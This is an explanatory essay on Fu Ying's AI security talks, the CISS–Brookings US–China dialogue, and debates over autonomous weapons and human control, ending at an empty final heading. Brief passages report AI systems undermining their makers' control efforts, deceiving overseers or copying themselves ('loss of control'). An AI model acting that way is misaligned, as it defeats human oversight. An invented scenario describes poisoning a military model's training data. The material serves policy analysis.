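# Fu Ying's talks on AI security and US–China AI dialogue

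## Who is Fu Ying, and how did she come to speak about AI?

Fu Ying is a Chinese diplomat and former vice minister of foreign affairs. Since 2019 she has spoken and written about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), above all its military use, and about whether China and the United States can manage those risks together. She is the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since October 2019 CISS has held unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

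Her earlier career had little to do with technology. According to CISS, she joined the foreign ministry in 1978, worked mostly on Asia, and served in the UN peacekeeping mission in Cambodia in 1992. She became ambassador to the Philippines in 1998, to Australia in 2004 and to the United Kingdom in 2007. A biography from the Paris Peace Forum lists her as vice minister from 2009, first for European and then for Asian affairs. From 2013 to 2018 she chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and was the legislature's spokesperson. She was then the committee's vice-chair until 2023. She had left the foreign ministry but still held public office when she gave her first two big AI talks, in November 2019 and February 2020, so "retired official" describes her only loosely.

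CISS opened in November 2018 and began working on AI almost immediately. In 2019 Fu led work on a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be "safe/secure and controllable", as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) recount in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They count her among China's "policy entrepreneurs", well-connected experts who promote an idea until the government takes it up. They also write that policy ideas often reach China's leadership through academics, and that Tsinghua's are especially well placed to convey them.

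The slash in "safe/secure" is there because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. AI safety is the prevention of harm from AI that fails or that people misuse. AI security is protection from hostile acts and threats between states. A committee under China's science ministry issued eight principles for AI in 2019, and one of them is *anquan kekong*. The English text of Fu's talk that year translates this as "security and controllability", but her later essay, *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, uses "safety and controllability". Her own centre, CISS, also translates *anquan* as "security" in its name and as "safety" in the English title of *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*. Depending on the translator, an English reader may therefore think she is discussing faulty software or rival armies, when the Chinese can cover both.

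### What a former official can say

The talks with Brookings are a Track II dialogue, which means regular unofficial talks between experts and former officials of two countries, who do not bind their governments. CISS counts 14 rounds since 2019. Official talks between the two governments have been much rarer. The last official AI talks took place in May 2024, and the two presidents agreed on new ones only in May 2026, as CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, explains in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026).

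A former vice minister like Fu can suggest a limit on some weapon and listen to the objections without committing China to anything. If a serving vice minister suggested it, the other side would treat it as an offer and want to know who authorised it and what China expected in return. She can also speculate about the future or admit a fault on her own side. Fu did a little of this in 2019, when she said that China ought to publish proper translations of its major policy documents and explain itself sooner when foreigners misunderstand them.

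Often, though, she doesn't use this freedom and repeats official positions, sometimes in official wording. The 2019 talk ends with a quotation from President Xi Jinping and a hope for a "community with shared future", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. In the later essay, she describes China's approach to AI as guided by Xi's "Thought on Diplomacy" and goes through the government's initiatives without criticising any. Readers therefore learn little about her private views when she agrees with Beijing. They can learn more from the places where she concedes something or goes into more detail than the official line requires.

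### The New Economy Forum, November 2019

On 21 November 2019, Fu spoke at the New Economy Forum in Beijing, in a session on AI's challenge to humanity. The biographer Walter Isaacson chaired the session, and the other speakers were Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. An edited English version of her remarks came out that December as Fu's *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019). CISS later posted the Chinese text with a rougher English version, under the title *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (Fu, 2020).

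She began from the premise that superintelligent AI was still far away. She said AI had overtaken people in some specific tasks and under specific conditions, though the range was widening quickly. This part of the talk has aged the most, as a statement she signed in July 2025 shows. The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to its signatories, some AI systems can already undermine their makers' efforts to control them, and show a tendency to do so.

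The United States led in AI innovation, Fu said, and China came second and was quick to put AI to mass use, so the two had a special duty to think ahead. But first they had to decide whether to do this together or "turn each other into enemies", and the rest of the talk depends on that question. If they worked together, she said, they could help the world avoid the technology's risks, but otherwise each would use it to weaken or hurt the other. She pointed to the Cold War, in which Washington and Moscow went through several crises, some of which threatened all of humanity, before they arrived at some self-restraint. She asked whether China and the United States needed a bigger crisis to find the right path.

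In the later essay, Fu recalls Kissinger answering that the basic issue was indeed whether the two countries were entering a truly adversarial relationship. He warned that if they diverged, they would compete across the whole world and divide it.

The Cold War example is a good argument for talking early but a weaker one for settling the relationship first, because the United States and the Soviet Union never settled theirs. They agreed on arms control and verification while each still had weapons aimed at the other, as Fu herself recounts in the essay. She also reports that Kissinger and his co-authors thought absolute trust between nations was impossible but some mutual understanding was achievable. Such understanding requires much less than partnership. If it is enough, talks on AI can start before the United States and China decide whether they are partners or enemies. The CISS–Brookings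 talks continued as relations got worse, which suggests that at least talking is feasible.

Fu argued that the United States and China should choose partnership because they depended on each other. American companies led in technology, especially semiconductors, and American universities led the world. China had the largest user market, which allowed developers to test and improve algorithms faster. Researchers in the two countries also often worked together. Fu cited figures from Clarivate Analytics, a data company, showing about 4,000 jointly written AI papers between 2013 and 2017. She argued that neither country could monopolise progress and that both would lose from decoupling, the deliberate cutting of technological and commercial ties. China would have to find other partners or build its own solutions, and American companies would lose position and influence as a result.

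The joint papers are decent evidence of cooperation. In the later essay Fu adds, citing Stanford University's *AI Index 2022*, that Chinese and American researchers wrote more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than researchers from any other two countries. It is less clear whether the papers show dependence, since counting them doesn't measure how well either side would manage alone. The warning that decoupling would push China towards self-reliance also has a problem, because China's government had already listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses in its 2017 AI plan and meant to fix them. American pressure may well have sped up the move towards self-reliance, but it can't fully explain it.

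Fu also described how China was regulating AI at home. She said lawmakers traditionally wait for society to reach a consensus before they regulate, but AI needs governance as soon as people start using it. The Chinese government was therefore encouraging the industry while giving it general guidelines: the eight principles, 20 pilot zones by 2023 to test them, a consent requirement for personal data in the draft civil code, and a regulation on children's data. She wanted these rules to be compatible with those of other countries, especially the United States.

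### "A" centre or "the" centre?

In Fu's view, American fear that China wants to dominate AI came partly from a misreading of the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. She said China wanted to become one of the world's centres of AI innovation by 2030, not the only one.

The Chinese phrase, which appears in the Xinhua news agency's interview with a vice minister of science, *科技部副部长解读我国首个人工智能发展规划* (Chen, Yu and Hu), is 世界主要人工智能创新中心, word for word "world main AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, so translators have to choose one, and in 2017 their choices differed. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which many English-speaking analysts use, has "the world's primary AI innovation center". The State Council's own English website had "a global innovation center", in *China issues guideline on artificial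 intelligence development* (2017), and AP's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* also uses "a". This much favours Fu, but the day after the plan came out, China's state broadcaster CGTN told its English-speaking audience that the goal was "the world's premier AI innovation center", in Wang's *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (2017), so if this was a misreading, a Chinese state outlet made it too.

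The grammar allows Fu's version but doesn't require it. "Exclusive" is her own word, and even DigiChina's "primary" allows for lesser centres elsewhere. But Chinese has a simple way to say "one of", the ending 之一. Fu uses it in the Chinese text of her talk, where she restates the goal as 世界创新中心之一, "one of the world's innovation centres". The State Council's phrase lacks that ending and includes 主要, "main", which she leaves out.

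The article probably matters less than she suggests, because the fear doesn't depend on it. The State Council also wrote of building a "first-mover advantage", of bringing China's AI theory, technology and applications to world-leading levels by 2030, and of occupying the "commanding heights" of the technology. Even its mild English summary includes the use of AI in military command and equipment. Fu's Chinese text gives the world-leading goal for 2030. The rougher English version softens it to a move "to the forefront", and the edited English version keeps only the "major innovation center" for that year. The omission is awkward because her talk asks for better translations.

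Still, a goal in a plan doesn't establish a capability, or even a settled intention. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written by the analysts who translated the plan, describes plenty of vagueness and "grandiose ambitions" as typical of such documents, but also identifies real signals of policy. Fu was right that the plan doesn't call for an AI monopoly. Her description of its targets as "quite reasonable expectations" is harder to accept as a full account, since a rival could understand the plan correctly and still worry.

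### Munich

Three months later, on 15 February 2020, Fu and Schmidt met again at a town hall on AI at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence and foreign policy officials. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, organised the event. Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, moderated, and John Allen, then president of Brookings, commented. The fullest account is *China and the US Should Join Hands in AI Governance* (2020), a summary by CISS, Fu's own centre.

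She spoke mostly about civilian life. She cited a CISS report in which more than half of young Chinese people worried about unemployment. She expected AI to replace most routine work and create new work, as earlier technological revolutions had, and she wanted governments to prepare for this. She and Schmidt agreed that protecting personal data is compatible with using new technology. Her evidence came from visits to companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen, where some healthcare firms promised to mask their clients' data. These promises are weak evidence for so broad a claim, and the summary has no example of anyone checking whether the firms kept them.

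She was more interesting on law because she addressed the risks of acting both too late and too early. She said AI changes so fast that problems can arise, and even become entrenched, before a society has agreed on how to respond, so lawmakers need to work in shorter cycles. But rules that come too early can hold the technology back. She called this a hard problem and didn't claim that China had solved it.

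An audience member asked whether differences between Chinese and Western values would affect the use of AI. Fu replied that ordinary Chinese people also recognise peace, prosperity, human rights and privacy as basic values, and that the differences lie more in how people interpret and describe them. She gave China's regulation on children's data as an example. This is a convenient choice because hardly anyone opposes protecting children, and it doesn't address harder disagreements, such as how far a state may use AI to watch its own citizens.

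Allen, not Fu, spoke about military AI. He said that it could make armed forces more efficient and reduce casualties, but that keeping effective human control would be difficult, and that both the design and the use of such systems should have ethical oversight. Fu's views on the subject appeared later that year in the essays she and Allen wrote.

Her more recent visits to Munich have been about geopolitics rather than AI. In February 2025 she sat on a panel about maritime disputes in the Indo-Pacific with the Philippine foreign secretary, Singapore's defence minister and a US senator, according to CISS's *Making Waves* (2025). She defended China's claims in the South China Sea and said that China had not accepted "competition" as a definition of its relations with the United States, a remark also reported in CGTN's *Fu Ying* (2025). She returned in February 2026, and the summary *Fu Ying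 on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* covers her reflections on US pressure on Europe and China's opportunity there. She hoped for more technological cooperation, but the summary does not mention the risks of AI.

### Later appearances on AI

- **March 2024, Beijing.** Fu signed an IDAIS statement that proposed "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval.
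- **September 2024, Venice.** She signed a second IDAIS statement, which called AI safety a "global public good".
- **February 2025, Paris.** She spoke on a panel at a side event of the AI Action Summit and published an article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025).
- **July 2025, Shanghai.** She took part in another IDAIS meeting, on AI systems that deceive people or escape their control, and signed its statement.
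- **September 2025 or later.** She published the essay in which she looks back on the 2019 forum and Kissinger's work on AI.

Tsinghua also co-hosts the World Peace Forum, a yearly security conference in Beijing. In July 2025, CISS helped run a panel there on AI in armed conflict. Xiao Qian spoke for the centre, and CISS (2025) does not name Fu among the speakers. Xiao warned that AI gives people less time to decide in a crisis, which makes unintended escalation more likely.

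## What does she say about military AI, and what did she and John Allen agree on?

Fu's most detailed account of military AI is an essay that the magazine *Noema* published on 17 December 2020, paired with one by John Allen of Brookings, a retired Marine general. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) reports on the first three rounds of the CISS–Brookings dialogue. These one-day rounds took place in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020, and online in October 2020 because of the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes *Noema*, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, helped to organise them. The participants had kept the discussions confidential until the essays were published.

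Each essay mixes its author's opinions with a report of what the group discussed. Fu usually writes "both sides" or "the Chinese side" when she is reporting. She uses no such label for her list of the dangers of AI weapons, so the list is best read as her own view, though Allen shares much of it.

### Three dangers

Fu's first worry is that attackers may be unable to limit the damage. The law of war requires distinction, which means attacking only military targets, and proportionality, which means not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. Fu doubts that existing AI can reliably satisfy either rule. She blames "inherent technical defects" without naming them. Allen writes more specifically that systems based on machine learning, which pick up patterns from examples, often fail in unexpected and poorly understood ways. A program that learned to recognise tanks in a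 desert might mistake tractors for tanks in a village, and its makers might find out only afterwards. Proportionality is even harder, because camera images don't show how much a bridge matters to the current campaign. If a strike kills far more people than the attacker intended, the other side may think it was deliberate and hit back harder.

The next danger she describes is bad data. Training data can contain unintended biases that lead the system to give commanders bad recommendations. Another country can also corrupt the data deliberately. Neither Fu nor Allen cites a real case, so the following example is invented.

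Suppose country A trains a program to find mobile missile launchers in satellite images. Its rival, country B, slips doctored images into the training data so that the program mistakes a certain kind of lorry for a launcher, hoping A will waste missiles on decoys in a war. A's engineers notice nothing, because their test images come from the same doctored collection. Two years later, during a dispute, ordinary lorries of that kind gather near the border and the program reports forty launchers. A's commander moves missile units forward. B's generals know they have no launchers there, so they conclude that A is preparing an attack. They put their own forces on alert, which A's commander takes as confirmation of the threat.

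People made every military decision in this story. Human control over the weapons wouldn't have prevented the crisis, because the commander had already been given the error as fact. Checking a second source of intelligence might have prevented it, if there was time. The speed of AI systems, which Allen lists among the group's shared concerns, takes away that time.

Fu says the remaining danger, which she calls the "ultimate challenge", is that people have to work with machines that lack judgment. She considers three ways of building AI: learning by trial and error, learning from examples with neural networks, and following rules written by experts. She argues that none of them reproduces human intuition, emotion, responsibility or values. The machines are also hard to interpret and have little common sense. An officer who gets a recommendation without understandable reasons can't easily tell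 whether it is good, and may either ignore the machine or trust it blindly.

She concludes that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would prohibit all of them, because she has just argued that no AI has a sense of responsibility. She probably means systems whose designers ignored the risks or left nobody answerable for the result, which would be a more workable but much weaker rule.

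### Ban or regulate?

Fu writes that some experts want a blanket ban on weapons that can identify and kill people on their own. She doesn't dispute their moral case, but she objects on practical grounds because a global consensus would be hard to reach, negotiations would drag on, and AI is developing so fast that its military use is "all but inevitable". She would rather require AI weapons to comply with existing law while countries work out further norms together. Zheng reported in *China-US relations* that she also called for an inclusive international committee to draft such norms at a Tsinghua forum that month.

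China's government makes a similar argument. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that the military use of AI was an irreversible trend and that weapons should always stay under human control, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

Fu's argument treats two different bans as one. She starts with weapons that select and kill people on their own, but then rejects "a total ban on AI weapons", a far larger category that would include a defence system that only shoots down missiles. Leading advocates of new rules ask for much less. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes prohibiting only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting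 the others by type of target, area, duration and scale. Military AI in general may well be inevitable, but that doesn't make every weapon the ICRC would prohibit inevitable.

The strongest reply to Fu's reliance on existing law is *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It begins with how hard it is in practice to distinguish lawful targets from people the law protects. Fighters often wear no uniform and hide among civilians, and a soldier in uniform stops being a lawful target when wounded or trying to surrender. An attacker therefore has to judge conduct and intentions, sometimes from a gesture or a tone of voice, and the two organisations argue that machines can't do this as people can. That argument is partly a forecast about technology, and AI has become much better at interpreting images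 and speech since 2021, but it would have to work in battle against enemies who are trying to fool it.

Their other argument, which doesn't depend on what AI can do, is that governments disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. One country may therefore build a weapon that another considers illegal, with both believing that they follow the law. This is a problem for Fu, because an agreement between Washington and Beijing to obey the law settles little if they interpret it differently. At UN talks in autumn 2021, the United States, Russia and India held that existing law was sufficient, while most of the states that gave a view wanted new law. China noted the disagreement and took no side.

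Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argues that a treaty doesn't need consensus. Governments whose efforts had been blocked negotiated treaties against landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017) in other forums, where they could vote and set deadlines. This shows that a treaty is possible, but the United States, China and Russia have joined none of the three, and Fu's subject is what the United States and China can agree on. Such treaties can also lose members. Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* notes that several European states announced or pursued plans to leave the landmine treaty in 2025.

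The ICRC has a better precedent in the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted by consensus before the weapons were widely used. All three powers joined it. The comparison is limited, though, because a blinding laser is a device with one particular effect, while autonomy is a software feature that can go into almost any weapon. Armies also want autonomy much more.

### The UN talks in 2026

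The talks have gone roughly as Fu predicted. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have ratified and where a single objection can stop a decision. The subject has been on its agenda since 2014. Before a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules.

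*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. (Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.) By two o'clock on the last night, the text only proposed to "negotiate" an "instrument" of uncertain legal force, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to these words too, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

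The countries gave themselves two more years to work out a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Fu was right that the negotiations were slow, but her softer alternative hasn't obviously done better. In early 2026, a summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI produced a non-binding joint declaration. China, the United States, Russia and Israel all refused to sign it, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. If the major powers won't sign even a non-binding declaration, the word "ban" can't be the main obstacle.

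There is still a case for small steps. Blanchard, who studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that "ban or bust" is a misleading way to frame the debate. Blanchard found that officials are considering many options in between, such as political declarations or guidance on how existing law applies. Some officials see these as steps towards later law, while others fear that a modest result will remove the chance of a serious one.

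Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, took a position close to Fu's in a 2026 lecture at Tsinghua. He said that a global convention is unrealistic for now, but that countries broadly agree that the law of war applies to AI weapons, that people must control the use of force, and that AI must stay out of nuclear command. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Geiss also wanted a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds. Scientists would define these thresholds, and he thought the United States and China should discuss them. Governments can agree on such general principles fairly easily, but it is harder for them to agree on what human control requires.

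### Five levels of autonomy

The Chinese participants in the dialogue proposed grading weapons by how autonomous they are, which could help with this. As an example, Fu gives five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The purpose is to make the human role at each level clearer and so easier to protect.

She names the levels but doesn't define them, so it's unclear how a semi-automated weapon differs from a partially automated one. The other names resemble those the car industry uses for self-driving cars, where the definitions depend on who watches the road and who has to take over when something goes wrong. A scale for weapons would need similar definitions.

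A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In one setting, it sends pictures to an operator who approves each strike. In another, it attacks unless the operator stops it. In a third, it carries on and attacks by itself when the enemy jams the radio link. A well-defined scale would put these settings on different levels. Two governments could then agree, for example, that no weapon above "conditionally automated" may attack people, and both would know what that meant. This would be progress because, as Blanchard notes, states still haven't fully agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

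But the level is a poor measure of danger. A fully automated drone might hunt warships over open sea for ten minutes, or armed men in a city for a day. Both uses are on the top level, but the second is far more dangerous to civilians. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the draft text that governments discussed in Geneva in September 2026 addressed the danger through limits on the type of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks. It also included a rule that only a human may change the target, and a way to switch the weapon off.

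The scale also wouldn't show whether the operator who approves a strike has enough time and information to refuse it. The same drone can change level mid-flight when it loses its radio link, or overnight with a software update, and an inspector who looked at it before and after would see no difference.

### What Allen reported

Allen's essay gives the clearest picture of the agenda. He lists four topics, all as questions:

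- **Off-limits targets.** Do AI weapons need special limits on what they may attack, or "AI-free zones" where nobody may use them?
- **Proportionality and human oversight.** How can these help countries avoid escalation that neither side intended?
- **Off-limits data.** What data may armies use to train AI weapons, and should countries promise not to corrupt each other's?
- **Norm-building.** What part should the United States and China play in writing international norms?

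Fu describes much the same agenda and goes further on data. She wants norms for how armies collect, label and use it, and a minimum amount of data for training.

Fu and Allen also use "proportionality" in different senses. When Allen pairs it with distinction, he means the rule about civilian harm in an attack. Fu also cites the UN Charter and argues that a state defending itself must match its force to the seriousness of the attack. A missile strike that kills only soldiers can be proportionate in Allen's sense but disproportionate in Fu's if it answers a minor border incident. Fu's sense matters more for preventing escalation, but political leaders mostly make that judgment, so better targeting software wouldn't help much with it.

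Allen reports that both teams affirmed three points:

1. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly distinction and proportionality. Their developers and operators should have proper training and bear responsibility for this.
2. The weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", especially given their technical limits.
3. The two sides should keep talking about the risks and how to respond to them.

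Fu adds that both sides agreed on the need for military restraint. Allen also mentions that both wanted more testing and AI that is easier to explain.

The list is modest. The second point leaves open what "appropriate" means and whether a person must be able to stop a weapon or only watch it. Making developers responsible is the boldest part, because it would extend responsibility from the people who fire a weapon to the people who wrote its software. Neither essay gives an agreed answer to the questions Allen raised, such as which targets should be forbidden. The experts couldn't, or at least didn't, publish anything more specific, even though none of this bound either government.

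The argument about timing is Allen's own. He wrote in 2020 that most AI-enabled weapons were immature and not yet widely deployed, so the two countries had a rare chance to agree on limits. He warned that once armies have paid for such weapons and built their plans around them, they will be much less willing to give them up. By 2026 the ICRC was describing autonomous weapons as "already a reality". Activists cited by ABC News say, more cautiously, that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but have not been widely rolled out. On either account, the chance Allen described has shrunk. Fu doesn't address this drawback in her case for the slow approach.

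### The *Horizons* essay

Fu returned to military AI in a later essay, *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, published in the autumn 2025 issue of *Horizons* (CIRSD, *Horizons Autumn 2025 / Issue No. 32*, 2025). Much of the essay summarises *The Age of AI*, a 2021 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so separating her views from theirs takes some care.

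Fu herself argues that AI can follow rules and optimise but lacks "the moral reckoning that allows humans to reject war after witnessing suffering". She illustrates this with two examples from the book, Homer's *Iliad* and Picasso's *Guernica*.

This goes further than her 2020 essay, where she argued that machines' lack of emotion and judgment made mistakes and escalation more likely. Better data and software might reduce those mistakes, but they wouldn't give a weapon a conscience. Her premise is now very close to that of Human Rights Watch, which wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons partly because they lack judgment and compassion. Fu doesn't call for a prohibition or explain why a permanent moral defect requires only regulation.

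One possible answer is that emotions also make soldiers do terrible things. Russia argued at the UN in July 2022 that autonomous weapons can't panic as people do. Cuba replied that a human tendency to panic may be a good thing. Besides, the people who turn against wars are often civilians, voters and political leaders, and they will still be there when machines do the fighting. But they may see less of the suffering if their own side sends drones instead of soldiers, which seems a better reason to worry than the drone's lack of a conscience.

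The comparison with nuclear arms control comes mostly from the book. In Fu's summary, Kissinger and his co-authors argue that physical weapons leave traces when countries build and deploy them, while people can develop and run an AI program on any computer with a network connection. This makes it very hard for outsiders to check what a country has. They want a strategic framework for military AI even more sophisticated than the nuclear one. Fu reports this without objecting, but she criticizes the book for relying on Western thought and history and for offering few concrete solutions.

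The point about verification is too strong for the largest AI models, because training them takes huge data centres that are difficult to hide. It applies much better to the small programs that steer drones. It is also a problem for the Chinese five-level proposal, because a limit on a weapon's autonomy is mainly a limit on its software. Satellites can't show how autonomous a weapon is, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union could use them to count each other's missiles.

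The essay's most concrete idea comes from the dialogue with Brookings. Fu writes that the project is working on shared norms, such as building the law of war into AI weapons and banning their use against civilian infrastructure like nuclear power plants and large dams. Such a ban would partly answer Allen's question about which targets should be off-limits. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already restricts attacks on dams and nuclear power stations. China has joined that treaty, but the United States signed it and never ratified it, so a promise from both countries would still add something.

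Such a promise would also be easier to check than a level of autonomy, because everyone can see a broken dam. Observers couldn't tell whether AI chose the target, so a rule against attacking these sites with any weapon would avoid that problem.

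## What has the CISS–Brookings dialogue achieved?

After the three rounds that Fu and Allen described, the two teams kept meeting, online during the pandemic and later in third countries. They met in Munich every February from 2024 to 2026 and in Dubai in November 2025. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' April 2024 commentary *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The two teams' public webinar in January 2025, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, gives the best view of how the talks work.

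Allen left Brookings in 2022. By the time of the webinar, Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, had led the American team for "the past couple of years". On the Chinese side, CISS director Da Wei spoke at the Dubai round, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Deputy director Xiao Qian has taken part since 2019 and does much of the work of explaining the dialogue to the public.

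Fu helped to start the talks. Xiao told the webinar that Brookings approached her after a session on AI at the World Peace Forum in July 2019. Her present role is less clear. CISS's account of the Dubai round doesn't mention her, and neither does the team list in Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). But that list ends with a few "important team members who prefer not to be identified", so her absence is only weak evidence that she isn't involved. Her visible role is to argue publicly for cooperation. In February 2026, the month of the latest Munich round, she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

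### Memos and war games

Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue at Brookings, thought the most useful early step was an exchange of memos on how AI fails. If an army believes its rival doesn't understand these failures, it will expect the rival to rush, and may then skip its own safety checks to keep up. The memos showed each team that the other knew the dangers, which weakened this reason for skipping checks, at least among the people who read them.

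The teams also played through crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, began with short hypothetical cases, then ran games with Chinese and American players on the same team. In one type of game, an AI mistake during a conventional war threatens to escalate it. She wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. The two sides took turns proposing cases, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each side feared most.

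This is a sensible way to get people to go beyond their prepared statements. But cooperation is easiest in a game about an accident that nobody wanted, and such a game is poor practice for a crisis in which one side is lying.

### Two glossaries

The dialogue's best-known product is a pair of glossaries of AI terms, one written by each team and both published in August 2024. The American team added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) stresses that none of its definitions is official. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on the Chinese glossary, told the webinar that the aim was "understanding why we define things differently", in China Daily's wording.

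The entries on autonomous weapons show why this matters. The Americans use the Pentagon's definition: a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It covers weapons that an operator is watching and could stop. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese team quotes its government's 2022 paper to the UN, which would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. An unacceptable weapon must have at least five features:

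- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns and expands its functions in ways people can't predict.

A drone that hunts for radar vehicles by itself but has an off switch is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Under the Chinese definition it can't be an unacceptable one, because someone can stop it. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features in the Chinese definition, so China would give up very little by agreeing to ban such weapons. If the two governments announced a ban, many Americans would probably assume that it covered the drone.

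The teams also differ on "meaningful human control". The Chinese experts note that this is "not an official military term" and take it to mean that people confirm the weapon's actions at critical points, such as before a strike. The Americans ask more of the person. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have proper training on a tested weapon. An officer who approves forty targets in a minute without looking at them might satisfy the Chinese wording but not the American one. (The American text comes from two scholars. The Pentagon's own rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".)

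The glossaries didn't settle any of these differences, but they can stop negotiators from mistaking a shared phrase for an agreement.

### Essays side by side

The dialogue's paper on military AI, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and three other members, came out in November 2025. It is a set of signed essays rather than a text that both teams endorsed. Sisson describes an AI-powered military crisis in four phases: a technical failure or a government's decision starts it, a military system acts, the action does damage, and the other side responds, perhaps with AI of its own.

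Sisson then asks which dangers the two countries should tackle first. They could rank the dangers by probability times seriousness, but nobody has a good way to estimate the probabilities. They could count the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system, but would miss the unforeseen ones. Or they could start with the technology closest to use, but would have to predict how fast it develops. Sisson doesn't think any of the three is clearly better. Sun Chenghao of CISS prefers to start with mature systems while monitoring newer ones. Sun also warns that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight", a concern similar to the American side's in the glossary.

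Kahl's contribution is the most practical. He suggests that the two countries notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled weapons, agree on ways to check that an official message isn't a deepfake, and promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Under his proposals, a person would also have to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters at sea or in the air.

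A second collection, *AI risks from non-state actors*, by Kyle Chan of Brookings and three others, followed in 2026. Chan worries that terrorists and criminals will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He wants common safety guidelines, because otherwise attackers will use whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up emergency hotlines. Zheng Lefeng of CISS agrees that the two governments should cooperate but doubts this would be enough, since AI is cheap, easy to copy and already widespread.

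The agenda has also moved from weapons towards AI systems that escape human control. In Dubai, more than 30 participants discussed what "loss of control" means and ran exercises on AI systems that behave inconsistently. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026) reports that over 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich on 11–12 February 2026, where participants were still clarifying the term. The American glossary defines "loss of control" as a situation in which humans can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them or copies itself. Participants in Munich also discussed how AI affects nuclear and biological security.

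In June 2026, CISS published its own report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. All five essays are by Chinese members, and two include fairly specific proposals for a crisis. Qi Haotian of Peking University wants a channel used only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, faked or spreading. The two sides would exchange a short set of facts, such as the time, the affected sector and what they had done to contain it, and leave blame for later. Dong proposes that, when a suspicious video appears, the governments take a few hours to consult before they respond politically. Her model is the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up after one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy took almost twelve hours to receive and decode.

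### What the governments did

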